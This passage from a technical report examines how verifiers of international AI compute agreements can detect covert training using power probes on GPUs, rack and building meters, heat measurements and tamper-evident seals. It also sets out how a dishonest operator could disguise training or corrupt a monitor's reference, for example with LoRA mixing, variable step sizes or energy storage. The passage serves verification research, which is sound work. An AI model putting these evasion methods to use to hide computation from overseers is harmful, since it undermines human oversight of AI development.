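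A state-backed owner can pay for better attacks than academics have published and may be able to pressure the chipmaker and the company guarding the site. In a treaty between rivals, a valid report from such an owner should count as a declaration, which the verifier still has to confirm by other means.

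## Power probes on a single accelerator

A probe clamped around an accelerator's power cable avoids the main weaknesses of telemetry and attestation, because its readings don't depend on the operator's software or on a signing key inside the chip. Its usefulness depends on how much the current reveals about the computation and how hard it is to disguise one computation as another.

### Why computation shows in the current

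A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch uses a little energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* starts from a standard formula for a chip's power draw:

*P* = *αCV*²*f* + *P*<sub>static</sub>

*V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency, and *C* is the capacitance of the chip's circuits, meaning how much charge they hold at a given voltage. The activity factor *α* is the share of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. *P*<sub>static</sub> is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. A workload that switches more of the circuits has a higher *α*, so the chip draws more current.

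A GPU's load changes constantly as it runs one kernel after another. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, explain that the GPU finishes each step of a neural network before starting the next, and that its load drops sharply during the short wait between steps. Different kinds of steps also produce recognizably different signals. Training adds a slower rhythm that inference lacks. The current stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes, then dips briefly at each optimizer update.

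A Rogowski coil is a flexible loop of wire that closes around a power cable, so nobody has to cut the cable to install it. Changing current in the cable creates a changing magnetic field, which the coil turns into a voltage that a recorder can store. Gargiulo and Kulp used one on an NVIDIA H200 hosted by Amodo, as did Kimpson. Their probe doesn't respond to steady current or to changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so it can't measure average power. It can still pick up a training step that repeats once a second, because the faster fluctuations in current grow and shrink with each step. Kimpson notes that the probe misses any current the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board.

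Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about 10 million times a second, compared with once a second for the telemetry Rahman and Tajdari used. Nearly all of the signal from AI work was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6% when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a cheaper recorder would probably be good enough.

### The kind of work and the amount

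Power measurements are much less informative about how many operations a chip performed. If the chip performs *N* operations per clock cycle, each one uses

*r* = *αCV*² / *N*

not counting the static power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that *r* ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules on an A100. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic needs much less energy than 32-bit. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, *r* ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some values take more energy to multiply than others. Ten trillion operations at 2 picojoules each use 20 joules, but so do twenty trillion operations at 1 picojoule.

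Even if the verifier has a perfect meter and has confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format, the total energy can't, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do if it ran 16-bit arithmetic the whole time. This is a cautious upper limit, and it can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. In an experiment, a job with hidden work that took up 41% of the chip's capacity used the same total energy as a job with none.

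The limit falls to 5.9% under several conditions, including that the verifier can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and may assume that the hidden work resembles one of two measured examples. No method of confirming the clock speed is ready to deploy. The two H200 studies used a coil that can't register steady current, so they couldn't measure total energy. They inferred only the kind of work, from the pattern of the current over time.

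### From attack to defense

Earlier researchers had extracted cryptographic keys from the timing, power draw and sound of computers. Maia and colleagues used a $3 magnetic sensor, placed a few millimeters from a GPU's power cable, to reconstruct the structure of neural networks as deep as the 101-layer ResNet101. Their attacker could submit an input of known size but couldn't run code on the machine.

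Defenders were using the same signals by then. DARPA's *LADS*, a US military research program that dates from 2015, aimed to monitor small embedded devices from the outside by matching their radio emissions, sound, power and heat to the software that should be running. *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)* (Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues, 2021) describes a LADS project whose monitor kept working even after an attacker had taken complete control of the device. *EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to attestation. Its verifier has a device calculate a checksum of its own memory and measures the radio emissions during the calculation, because malicious code has to do extra work to fake the answer. On an Arduino, a simple hobbyist circuit board, EMMA detected four kinds of attack, each in all ten trials.

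Those devices were easier to monitor than an AI accelerator. The Arduino ran one short, known calculation, while a data center GPU may run many different programs in a day. The earlier projects were also designed to detect intruders, not a dishonest owner.

### Recognizing training

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. Most came from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three forms of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A random forest first classified each trace as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It used 30 features, most of which describe how the signal is spread across frequencies. None depended on the signal's overall strength.

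The detector was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen before, compared with 55% for guessing "training" every time. The dip in power during the optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. They recorded 680 more traces, covering four types of disguise on all 17 models. The table shows how often the detector recognized the disguised training, first after learning only from ordinary work and then after also learning from the other three disguises. The ranges are 95% intervals across the models.

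| Type of disguise | Learned from ordinary work only | Learned from other disguises too |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged training steps | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA training mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA changes few parameters, so its updates are short and hardly affect the forest, which calculates most of its features over the whole five seconds. The added rule looks for the dip directly and can override the forest's output when it finds one.

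Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch this particular disguise, so the result of at least 98% is less impressive than it looks. They also set its threshold to cause no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had held back. They didn't test the rule against an evader who knew about it. In a separate test, the forest was trained on all four disguises but not on the model being tested, and it caught the LoRA disguise 86–100% of the time without the rule. New disguises therefore seem to be a bigger problem for a verifier than new models.

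The disguises also reduced the amount of text processed per second by 28–69% compared with ordinary training of the full model. With the same chips, a 90-day training run would take between 125 and 293 days. This slowdown gives power probes an important advantage over unprotected telemetry, which an operator can falsify without slowing the job. An evader using LoRA is also more limited in what it can teach the model. However, the figures apply only to the disguises tried by Gargiulo and Kulp, who list the search for less restrictive ones as future work.

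A real data center would differ from this experiment in several ways. For inference, the GPU processed prompts but didn't generate answers, and generating answers is a large part of what a commercial service does. The GPU also repeated a single job throughout each trace. Every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update, so a verifier would need longer recordings for a model whose training steps take longer than five seconds. All the results come from one GPU, and Gargiulo and Kulp haven't shown that the detector works on another.

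### Comparing the current with declared work

In Kimpson's method, the operator declares what its GPU does, and the verifier checks whether the current looks like the declared work rather than looking for training. Scher and Thiergart proposed a check of this kind in which an inspector with temporary access to the operator's code would record approved jobs on the operator's machines, so that the hardware and software would be nearly the same in later checks. In *IDEA*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues had already compared embedded devices with an uncompromised reference device in a similar way.

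Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200. The declared work consisted of one small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and the GPU sitting idle. Kimpson trained an isolation forest only on recordings of this work. The forest repeatedly divides the data at random and gives a high score to any five-second window that it can separate from the rest in only a few divisions. Kimpson used a second set of recordings of declared work to choose the score above which the check flags a window. The two sets form the reference.

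The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by five types of disguise, although it had not learned from any examples of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the model was generating text and 0.1% of idle windows.

A verifier would probably watch a GPU continuously, so Kimpson also ran the check as a monitor that raises an alarm when the check flags three of five successive windows. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and the monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already active at the start of 47 episodes, and the median delay for the others was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

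These results are better than those of Gargiulo and Kulp, but the test was narrower. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, less than 1% as many as the largest model in the other study. The disguises didn't include the LoRA mixture that was hardest to detect in that study, and none adapted to the detector. In all 188 episodes, the GPU alternated between training and inference. When training and inference ran side by side, the check flagged every window, but one of these runs scored only slightly above the threshold.

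An alarm from this monitor means the GPU did something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a training run that threw away every update and so never changed the model. Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which lead to an investigation but aren't violations in themselves.

### Loud and silent failures

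Kimpson found that a bad reference can make the monitor fail in two ways. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during declared work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. For example, when Kimpson left both the idle GPU and prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work. Kimpson produced one by using idle recordings to set the threshold but not to train the forest. The forest then gave the idle GPU very high anomaly scores, which pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Since it raised no false alarms on the test day, a verifier might have preferred it to the monitor that worked.

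A dishonest operator could make the check fail silently by training a model while the verifier records the reference. Once about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold contained training, the check missed one of the hidden runs entirely. The verifier therefore has to make sure that only declared work runs during the recording. The probe can't establish this, because it has nothing to compare the current with until the reference exists. For those few hours the verifier needs another root of trust, such as inspectors who have examined the code and watch it being loaded. Kimpson points to the same difficulty in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors who compare warheads with a template must first show that the template is authentic.

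An honest reference can also be too short. In one test, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of text generation on a single day, and these wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. The main reference, which covered several days, didn't have this problem. The operator's work must also stay much the same, so the verifier will probably need new recordings if the operator starts serving a different model. Kimpson didn't test how quickly the need for recordings grows for an operator with many models.

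The verifier can test the monitor by running a known training job. The working monitor flagged every window of such jobs. The monitor that failed silently because of the idle recordings flagged only 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the failure. But this test doesn't reveal every failure. When training had corrupted the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of the known training but missed the hidden run completely. Ordinary training looks very different from declared work, while the hidden run looked much more like declared work.

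If the monitor misses known training, the verifier can be sure it is broken, but catching known training only suggests that it would catch other training that is about as conspicuous. A convincing test would need training that resembles the declared work as closely as an evader could manage, and the verifier may not know how close an evader could get.

### Alarms from 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds manageable, but a large AI company may have hundreds of thousands of chips. With 100,000 of them, the same rate would produce

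100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms per hour

or about 270,000 a day, far too many to investigate.

This calculation assumes that every chip behaves like the one Kimpson tested and does the same mix of work. The 8.8 hours consisted of 8.35 hours of idling, during which the only alarm occurred, and 28 minutes of inference. A data center that serves customers would be idle much less. With so little data on inference, Kimpson can say with 95% confidence only that the rate during inference is below 6.3 alarms per hour. At that upper limit, 100,000 busy chips would raise 630,000 alarms an hour, but the true number might be close to zero.

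A longer trial would narrow down the false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no alarms in *H* chip-hours of permitted work, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*H* per chip-hour with 95% confidence. To show that 100,000 busy chips would raise fewer than ten false alarms a day, the verifier would need about 720,000 chip-hours without an alarm, or 1,000 chips running for 30 days. The formula assumes that alarms occur independently. A software update could break that assumption by changing the current on every chip at once and setting off thousands of alarms, though these might be easy to explain.

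The verifier could instead put probes on a random sample of chips. A sample of 300 would probably catch a 1% cheating rate and would raise about 34 false alarms an hour at the rate Kimpson measured. But the operator can see which chips have probes and may move the hidden work to the others, so sampling only works if the operator can't tell which probes are recording or can't move the work in time.

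### Choosing between the two methods

| | Recognizing training | Comparing with declared work |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector learns from | Examples of training, inference and other work | Recordings of declared work only |
| What an alarm means | The GPU is probably training | The GPU is doing something undeclared |
| What the operator must disclose | Nothing about its permitted jobs | Every kind of job it runs |
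| Main weakness | Unfamiliar disguises and unfamiliar permitted work | An incomplete or corrupted reference |

Kimpson also trained a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design on recordings from the monitored GPU. It too detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of inference, whereas the comparison with declared work raised none. Twenty-eight minutes is too short to rank the two methods.

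Classifiers did worse on a setup that wasn't in their training data. Kimpson built two from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, one with the disguised traces and one without, and applied them to the new recordings. The classifier built with the disguised traces caught all three runs in which training and inference ran side by side, but it misclassified every window of declared prompt reading as training. The one built without them misclassified only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it missed one of the three side-by-side runs entirely. The two studies processed their signals differently, which may explain part of this. Even so, a verifier should test a classifier on the operator's own permitted work before relying on it.

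The choice between a classifier and comparison with declared work depends mostly on what the agreement permits. If operators may run anything except training, as most commercial clouds would insist, the verifier needs a classifier, because comparison would raise an alarm for every new customer program. If operators may run only a short list of approved jobs, as under an inference-only agreement that names the permitted models, comparison looks better, because an evader would have to imitate particular jobs rather than just avoid looking like training.

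Neither method can confirm which model is running. Maia and colleagues recovered a network's structure from the current, but found that the signal reflected the kind of operation, not the particular numbers in the calculation. In the opening example, the regulator might therefore learn from a probe that a chip is doing inference, but not whether it is using the approved weights.

Baker and colleagues think classification from broad measurements such as power draw is too coarse to achieve any of their verification goals on its own. They expect more from detailed physical signatures, which are closer to what Kimpson tested. But in 2025 they listed designing suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures as open problems.

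### What a probe is worth against each owner

A cloud provider rarely needs a probe to check a tenant, because it can rely on its own telemetry. A probe could be useful if the provider rents out whole machines and runs none of its own software on them, but such a tenant has the same powers as an operator.

A probe works best against an operator that controls the software but can't reach the hardware, because such an operator can't change the current without changing the computation. If another company runs the building, its staff could install and look after the probes. The verifier should still test the detector on the operator's actual workload before relying on it, since both studies used only one GPU.

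Once the owner has physical access, the verifier has to protect the probe, the cable it surrounds and its connection to the outside. Kimpson assumes that the operator can't touch the probe, and the results don't apply otherwise. An enclosure or seal could help prevent tampering. The verifier would also need access to every server. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), realistic agreements would rarely allow this. The paper proposes measuring the power of a whole facility instead.

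Cankaya's warning about secret tests on a replica also applies here. A state-backed owner could buy the same model of GPU and probe, then practice disguising training as inference until it passed. Neither study tested an opponent like this. The verifier can use probes to slow down cheating and to catch false telemetry when it doesn't match the measured current, but shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a state is complying.

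## Power and heat measured at rack and building level

A verifier that can't put a probe inside every server can use far fewer instruments by measuring electricity on the cable that feeds a whole rack or building. At 72 chips to a rack, about 1,400 rack meters would cover 100,000 chips, and a few meters could cover the building. Baker and colleagues think standard electricity meters might be enough for a building, whereas precise readings from individual chips may require altering each server to fit sensors between the chips and their power supplies.

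A meter on the power feed is also less intrusive, because nobody has to open the servers that hold a company's models. It measures the power used by chips the operator never declared, provided they draw it through the metered cable.

### What a shared meter loses

A shared meter measures the total power of everything connected to it. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put a single meter on a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and trained a classifier to recognize scientific programs. When a program ran alone on the rack, the classifier reliably recognized six of the ten programs. It did badly on some others, including one whose current was nearly constant. Copos and Peisert then summed recordings to simulate a shared rack, and average accuracy fell as the number of programs rose. The classifier could still pick out one program that drew a lot of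 power among ten others, with about 93% precision.

*WattScope* (Guan, Bashir and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much of a server's or rack's power each job uses, from one reading every five minutes. The average error was often below about 10%. But the method needs the number and type of running jobs from the operator's job scheduler, so a verifier who distrusts the operator can't rely on it. Kimpson notes that earlier studies of supercomputer power, including Copos and Peisert's, assumed the operator wasn't hiding anything.

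Power supplies and batteries between the chips and the meter can also smooth out fast changes before they reach it. A realistic building meter might take ten readings a second, about a million times fewer than the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a single GPU.

### The rhythm of synchronized training

In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time, then exchange gradients and wait for one another. They draw roughly 30% less power during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Because the chips do this together, the cycle shows up more strongly when many of them share a meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, proposes a way to detect it in a building's total power.

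Power swings that happen in step add up in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the training rhythm is 10,000 times as large as on one chip, but the random fluctuations are only about 100 times as large. On a single A100, which has no other chip to exchange gradients with, the researchers found that the rhythm changed the power draw by 0.4%.

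Inference has no comparably regular timing in their model, because a server that generates text for many users adds and removes requests at every step.

The training rhythm also drifts, which makes it harder to find. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1–2%. In simulation, a simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% of runs whose rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second.

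Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It works in three steps:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the median for that frame.
3. Find the best path through the frames, meaning one that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around much.

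The score of a path is

*V* = (*S* − *J*) / *N*

where *S* is the total strength along the path (on a logarithmic scale), *J* is the number of frequency steps it moves up or down, and *N* is the number of frames. A drifting rhythm still scores well because the path can bend to follow it. In random fluctuations, a path has to keep jumping to find strong frequencies, and each jump lowers its score. The tracker reports training if the best path scores above a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of windows without a large training run would exceed it.

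When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the tracker detected at least 96% of them from a single five-minute window, even at the largest drift tested. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, which smooths out most of a rhythm that repeats once a second. Five-minute readings like those in *WattScope* would therefore be useless for this purpose, and many buildings might need faster meters.

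### Disguised training over a whole day

The researchers simulated eight strategies for hiding the rhythm, using a total of 46 settings. The tracker caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. Adding random idle time hid at most 24% of windows, and hiding that many made training take 159% longer. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid most windows. This didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computing. The table compares two forms of this strategy.

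| | Average work per step tripled | Average work per step unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing to train equally well | 267% | 93% |

On the same chips, a 90-day run would take about 174 days if it needed 93% more computing. The researchers measured this penalty on a model with only 30 million parameters, and better settings reduced it to 81%. The penalty could be larger or smaller for a frontier model.

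The results for a whole day may look surprisingly poor, given that a day contains 288 five-minute windows and the tracker catches 27% of them even against the better disguise. If the windows were independent, the chance of missing all 288 would be about one in 10<sup>39</sup>.

But the windows all come from the same run, which kept the same basic rhythm and background jobs all day. Some combinations of rhythm and background jobs are easy to track, while others are almost undetectable. At certain rhythms, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of a disguised run's windows, and in 15 of the 200 simulated runs it flagged 2% or fewer. The 27% flag rate averages easy and difficult runs, so watching a difficult run for another hour mostly gives the verifier more weak evidence.

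A single flagged window isn't enough to accuse anyone either, because a compliant building would produce about three a day. The researchers therefore combine the evidence from successive windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run, and convert it into a factor:

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

Here *p* is roughly the share of the 5,000 windows that scored at least as high. A score in the top 1% gives a factor of 5, while a middling score gives about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. This keeps the false-alarm rate at about 0.1% per run, however long the verifier watches, if the windows of a compliant building are independent.

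In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms. At that rate, 1,000 monitored buildings would produce one or two a day, compared with the hundreds of thousands that probes on individual chips might produce. A more serious problem is that the test missed 13% of disguised runs. In 25 of those, the evidence wasn't building up at all, so this test would never have caught them.

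### Simulated traces and other periodic loads

All of these power traces are simulated. The training part comes from a model by Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements but couldn't test it quantitatively because data on whole facilities are proprietary. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. The detection rates are therefore promising, but a regulator can't assume the method will perform as well in an actual building. The researchers plan to measure a real multi-GPU run with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

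Other periodic loads also set off the detector. The researchers tested three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker alone on five loads that didn't train a model, and each classifier labeled all five as training in at least 97% of traces. The loads included a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and the oscillation of a chip's own power controller. Large batches of offline inference might look similar. The verifier could keep a list of harmless periodic loads at each site, but an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

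The method suits an inference-only agreement better than a cap on training. In the simulations, small training and fine-tuning jobs used 10% of the power at full load, and the threshold allowed for them. If an agreement permitted larger runs, the tracker would detect those too but couldn't distinguish them from forbidden ones.

It is also unclear how well the tracker would find a small training run among a large amount of inference. It caught every run in a test that reduced the main run's share of power to as little as 20%, but the rest of the power went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms, rather than to inference. The study did not cover training that isn't synchronized or whose rhythm lies outside the tracked range.

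### Batteries and power smoothing

The tracker depends on the rhythm reaching the meter. Equipment that removed half of the signal near the training frequency reduced detection by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90–100% of the signal near the middle of the range, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

A large enough energy store could erase the rhythm by charging and discharging in time with the training, so that the building draws constant power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham didn't simulate this, but they list it as an important limitation. The operator would have to buy and maintain the equipment and would lose some energy in every cycle, but the training itself wouldn't slow down. Storage could therefore be much cheaper for an evader than the simulated disguises.

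Training causes rapid swings in power draw that are a problem for electricity grids, so an honest operator may install energy storage to smooth them. Installing storage is therefore not evidence of cheating.

The verifier can respond by placing a meter between the energy store and the chips. It could also measure the power going in and out of the store, which must follow the training rhythm to cancel it. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters must move there too, and the verifier loses much of the convenience of measuring at the building. An agreement could require operators to declare all storage and let inspectors check the wiring before choosing where to put the meters.

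### Comparing power with declared work

A verifier can also use a meter for power accounting, which compares the power a site draws with what its declared chips and jobs should need. Baker and colleagues describe three versions.

In the simplest check, meters show how many chip-hours were active, and the verifier calculates how many the declared work should have needed if run efficiently. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on chips with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Well-run training commonly reaches about half of peak speed, so the run should take about 556,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 720,000, the declared run doesn't account for 23% of them. But an honest operator whose software reached only 39% of peak speed would have about the same gap. The verifier might have to help such an operator improve its software or accept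 a wide margin of error.

Another version compares the detailed pattern of power with the declared work, as Kimpson did for a single GPU. The remaining one converts energy directly into a number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same three researchers as the tracking study, shows why this conversion is so imprecise. They calculate an upper limit on the hidden work that a perfect meter could miss:

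*H* = *u* × (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) / *r*<sub>hidden</sub> + *B*

*H* is the hidden work as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format, and *u* is the declared work as a fraction of the same maximum. Declared work uses between *r*<sub>low</sub> and *r*<sub>high</sub> of energy per operation, and hidden work uses at least *r*<sub>hidden</sub>. *B* is the hidden work that could be done with the energy the verifier can't assign with certainty to idle power and other overheads.

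On an A100, with declared work in a 16-bit format and *u* at 0.42, the formula gives

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

This is the 116% limit from the single-chip experiments. At higher values of *u*, the chip has too little free time for that much hidden work. Rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware would lower the limit to about 34%, but only if the verifier also knew the prover's clock speed. Otherwise it would stay near 100%.

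The two studies are compatible because the pattern of power over time can reveal that many chips are working in step, even though total energy is a poor guide to how many operations they performed. A building meter is therefore more promising for detecting a large training run than for enforcing a limit on operations.

The researchers haven't extended the energy limit from one chip to a building, where some of the uncertainties would be larger. A building's meter also measures cooling and power conversion, and the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among the chips. Guan and colleagues put the ratio of total energy to computing energy at about 1.1 for Google's data centers. Suppose a site has 1,000 servers like the DGX B300, which together draw 14.5 megawatts, and the verifier knows only that this ratio is between 1.10 and 1.15. That leaves 725 kilowatts of uncertainty, enough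 to run another 50 servers, or 400 GPUs, at full power.

Power accounting also misses any electricity that isn't metered. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

### Measuring the heat

Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Baker and colleagues suggest using heat emissions and cooling equipment to check power readings. Power from an undeclared generator wouldn't show on the electricity meter, but the heat from the chips using it would still have to leave the building.

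In a liquid-cooled data center, the verifier could calculate the heat from the flow of coolant and its rise in temperature:

*Q* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*

where *m* is the mass of coolant per second, *c* is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, and Δ*T* is the temperature rise. If 100 kilograms of water per second warms by 10°C, it carries away about 4.2 megawatts. An error of half a degree in the temperature rise would change the result by 210 kilowatts, or about 14 DGX B300 servers at full load. The same formula works for exhaust air, though the verifier would have to measure the air leaving through every outlet. An infrared camera shows which surfaces are hot, so it could help find racks that should be idle, but it doesn't directly measure how much heat they release.

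Thermal readings change too slowly to show the rapid power swings of training, because metal and coolant take time to warm up and cool down. If a cooling system acts as a simple filter with a one-minute response time, a power swing that repeats every second reaches the sensor at less than 1/300 of its original size, while a change that lasts an hour comes through almost completely. Thermal readings could therefore help a verifier estimate energy use over hours or notice that a supposedly idle hall is busy, but they probably couldn't distinguish training from inference when both use similar amounts of power.

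The evidence for thermal verification is thin. Baker and colleagues mention heat as a cross-check but report no measurements. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* names a thermal camera beside the rack as a possible sensor and leaves it for future work. It also cites Chaudhuri and colleagues, who learned about the AI models being run from GPU power and temperature, using readings available to software on the machine. None of this work gives a detection rate or false-alarm rate for independent readings of coolant, exhaust air or infrared radiation in an AI data center. A verifier would need to measure both in trials where the operator adjusts the pumps and fans to mislead it.

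### What a shared meter is worth against each owner

A building meter adds little for a cloud provider checking a tenant, because it can't show which tenant caused a repeating pattern in power use. Rack meters are more useful, especially if one tenant rents the whole rack, because the provider can compare the meter readings with its own telemetry.

A shared meter works best when the operator controls the software but rents space in another company's building. The operator can't reroute the cables or install a large battery without the landlord's help, and the landlord may already meter each rack for billing. If those meters are fast enough, the verifier could test rhythm tracking at little cost. Until someone has tested it at real facilities, an alarm should lead to questions or an inspection, not a penalty.

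An owner with physical access controls everything behind the meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the owner can't tamper with the meter itself, so someone has to protect it. Inspectors must also check for batteries, generators and unmetered cables, and return often enough to catch new ones. With those precautions, a shared meter could make hidden training considerably more expensive.

A state-backed owner can afford the storage that the tracking study left out, and can justify it as protection for the grid, so the verifier shouldn't rely on rhythm tracking in that case. It can put more trust in the capacity of the electricity supply, if inspectors have confirmed there is no other power source. A 15-megawatt feed can't keep many more than 8,000 GPUs like those in the DGX B300 running at full power, however the owner disguises the workload.

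## Tamper-evident enclosures and seals

Meters, probes and signing keys are useful only if nobody has interfered with them since the last inspection, and enclosures and seals help the verifier check that. If an inspector examined a rack in March and finds its seal intact in June, the verifier has some reason to believe the same chips, cables and instruments are still in place. The verifier still needs the instruments or records protected by the seal for evidence of what the chips computed between inspections.

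### Resisting, recording or responding

Tamper-evident designs record interference, tamper-responding designs react to it, and tamper-resistant designs, such as hard metal cases, make it difficult. Many products combine these protections.

Whether tamper evidence is enough depends on whether the verifier only needs to check what chips computed or also needs to prevent their later use. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Seals can deter an adversary who wants to cheat secretly, but not a government that openly abandons an agreement. To stop that government from using its chips afterward, the enclosure would have to disable them before anyone could remove the controls.

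A false alarm in a tamper-responding enclosure has immediate consequences. If the enclosure erases a signing key by mistake, an honest owner can no longer prove what the chip computed, and if it destroys the chip, the owner loses an expensive machine. If a tamper-evident seal breaks by accident, the owner only has to answer questions about it.

### How the main designs work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, relies heavily on seals with unique patterns. IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes a metal seal with a cap and a base, each with unique markings on the inside. An inspector threads a wire around the item and closes the seal over the wire's ends. At the next visit, an inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal to headquarters, where staff verify it.

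The IAEA's COBRA seal uses a cable with many optical fibers. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, and a camera records the pattern of light that comes through the rest. The pattern should be the same at the next inspection, so a counterfeiter would have to reproduce a random pattern. The IAEA deploys about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually together with metal ones.

Other enclosures detect tampering electronically. A thin conductor runs back and forth through the wall, and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance. Cutting or drilling through the conductor changes the reading, and the circuit then erases the keys. The circuit needs a battery to keep working when someone disconnects the power.

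*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another kind of sensor, which Staat and colleagues proposed in 2021. It fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures their reflections, which a breach would probably change. According to Petrie and Aarne, tests of the prototype have so far used only metal probes.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny, accidental differences in hardware into a secret key. A PUF in an enclosure needs no battery and could use differences in the electrical properties of a mesh inside the wall. The device measures the mesh whenever it needs the key, so after someone damages the wall, the device can't produce the right key and its signatures no longer match.

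However, producing the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect a PUF to need active sensors as well to stop fast attacks. The key also exists inside the chip while the device is using it, so the wall has to keep an attacker from reaching the chip's internal wiring during that time.

The enclosure can also be a room. Guards and cameras monitor who enters and what they touch, and the equipment inside doesn't need to be modified. Petrie and Aarne point out that the enclosure could be a whole data center, which would be quick to set up but would leave many people and machines inside it.

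### What manufacturers have built at small scale

Tamper-responding hardware has been on sale since the 1990s, mostly to protect cryptographic keys in banks and governments. The US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. The table shows their physical requirements, as summarized in AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and, for level 4, also in atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019).

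| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and a covering that hides the internal parts |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that responds to tampering at its covers and doors; any seals must be individually identifiable |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, with protection against abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults |

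At Levels 3 and 4, the top two, the device should immediately erase any unprotected secrets when it detects tampering. Level 3 mainly covers the places where a technician would normally open the case, and Level 4 also covers intrusion through the case's walls.

IBM introduced its 4758 coprocessor, a plug-in card for servers, in August 1997. In November 1998, according to IBM, the card became the first product to reach Level 4 under the original version of the standard. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card would erase its secrets if it sensed penetration, radiation, or an abnormal voltage or temperature. IBM also sold versions with weaker protection. One reached only Level 3 because it relied mainly on a cover switch (IBM, 2000) rather than a conductive mesh.

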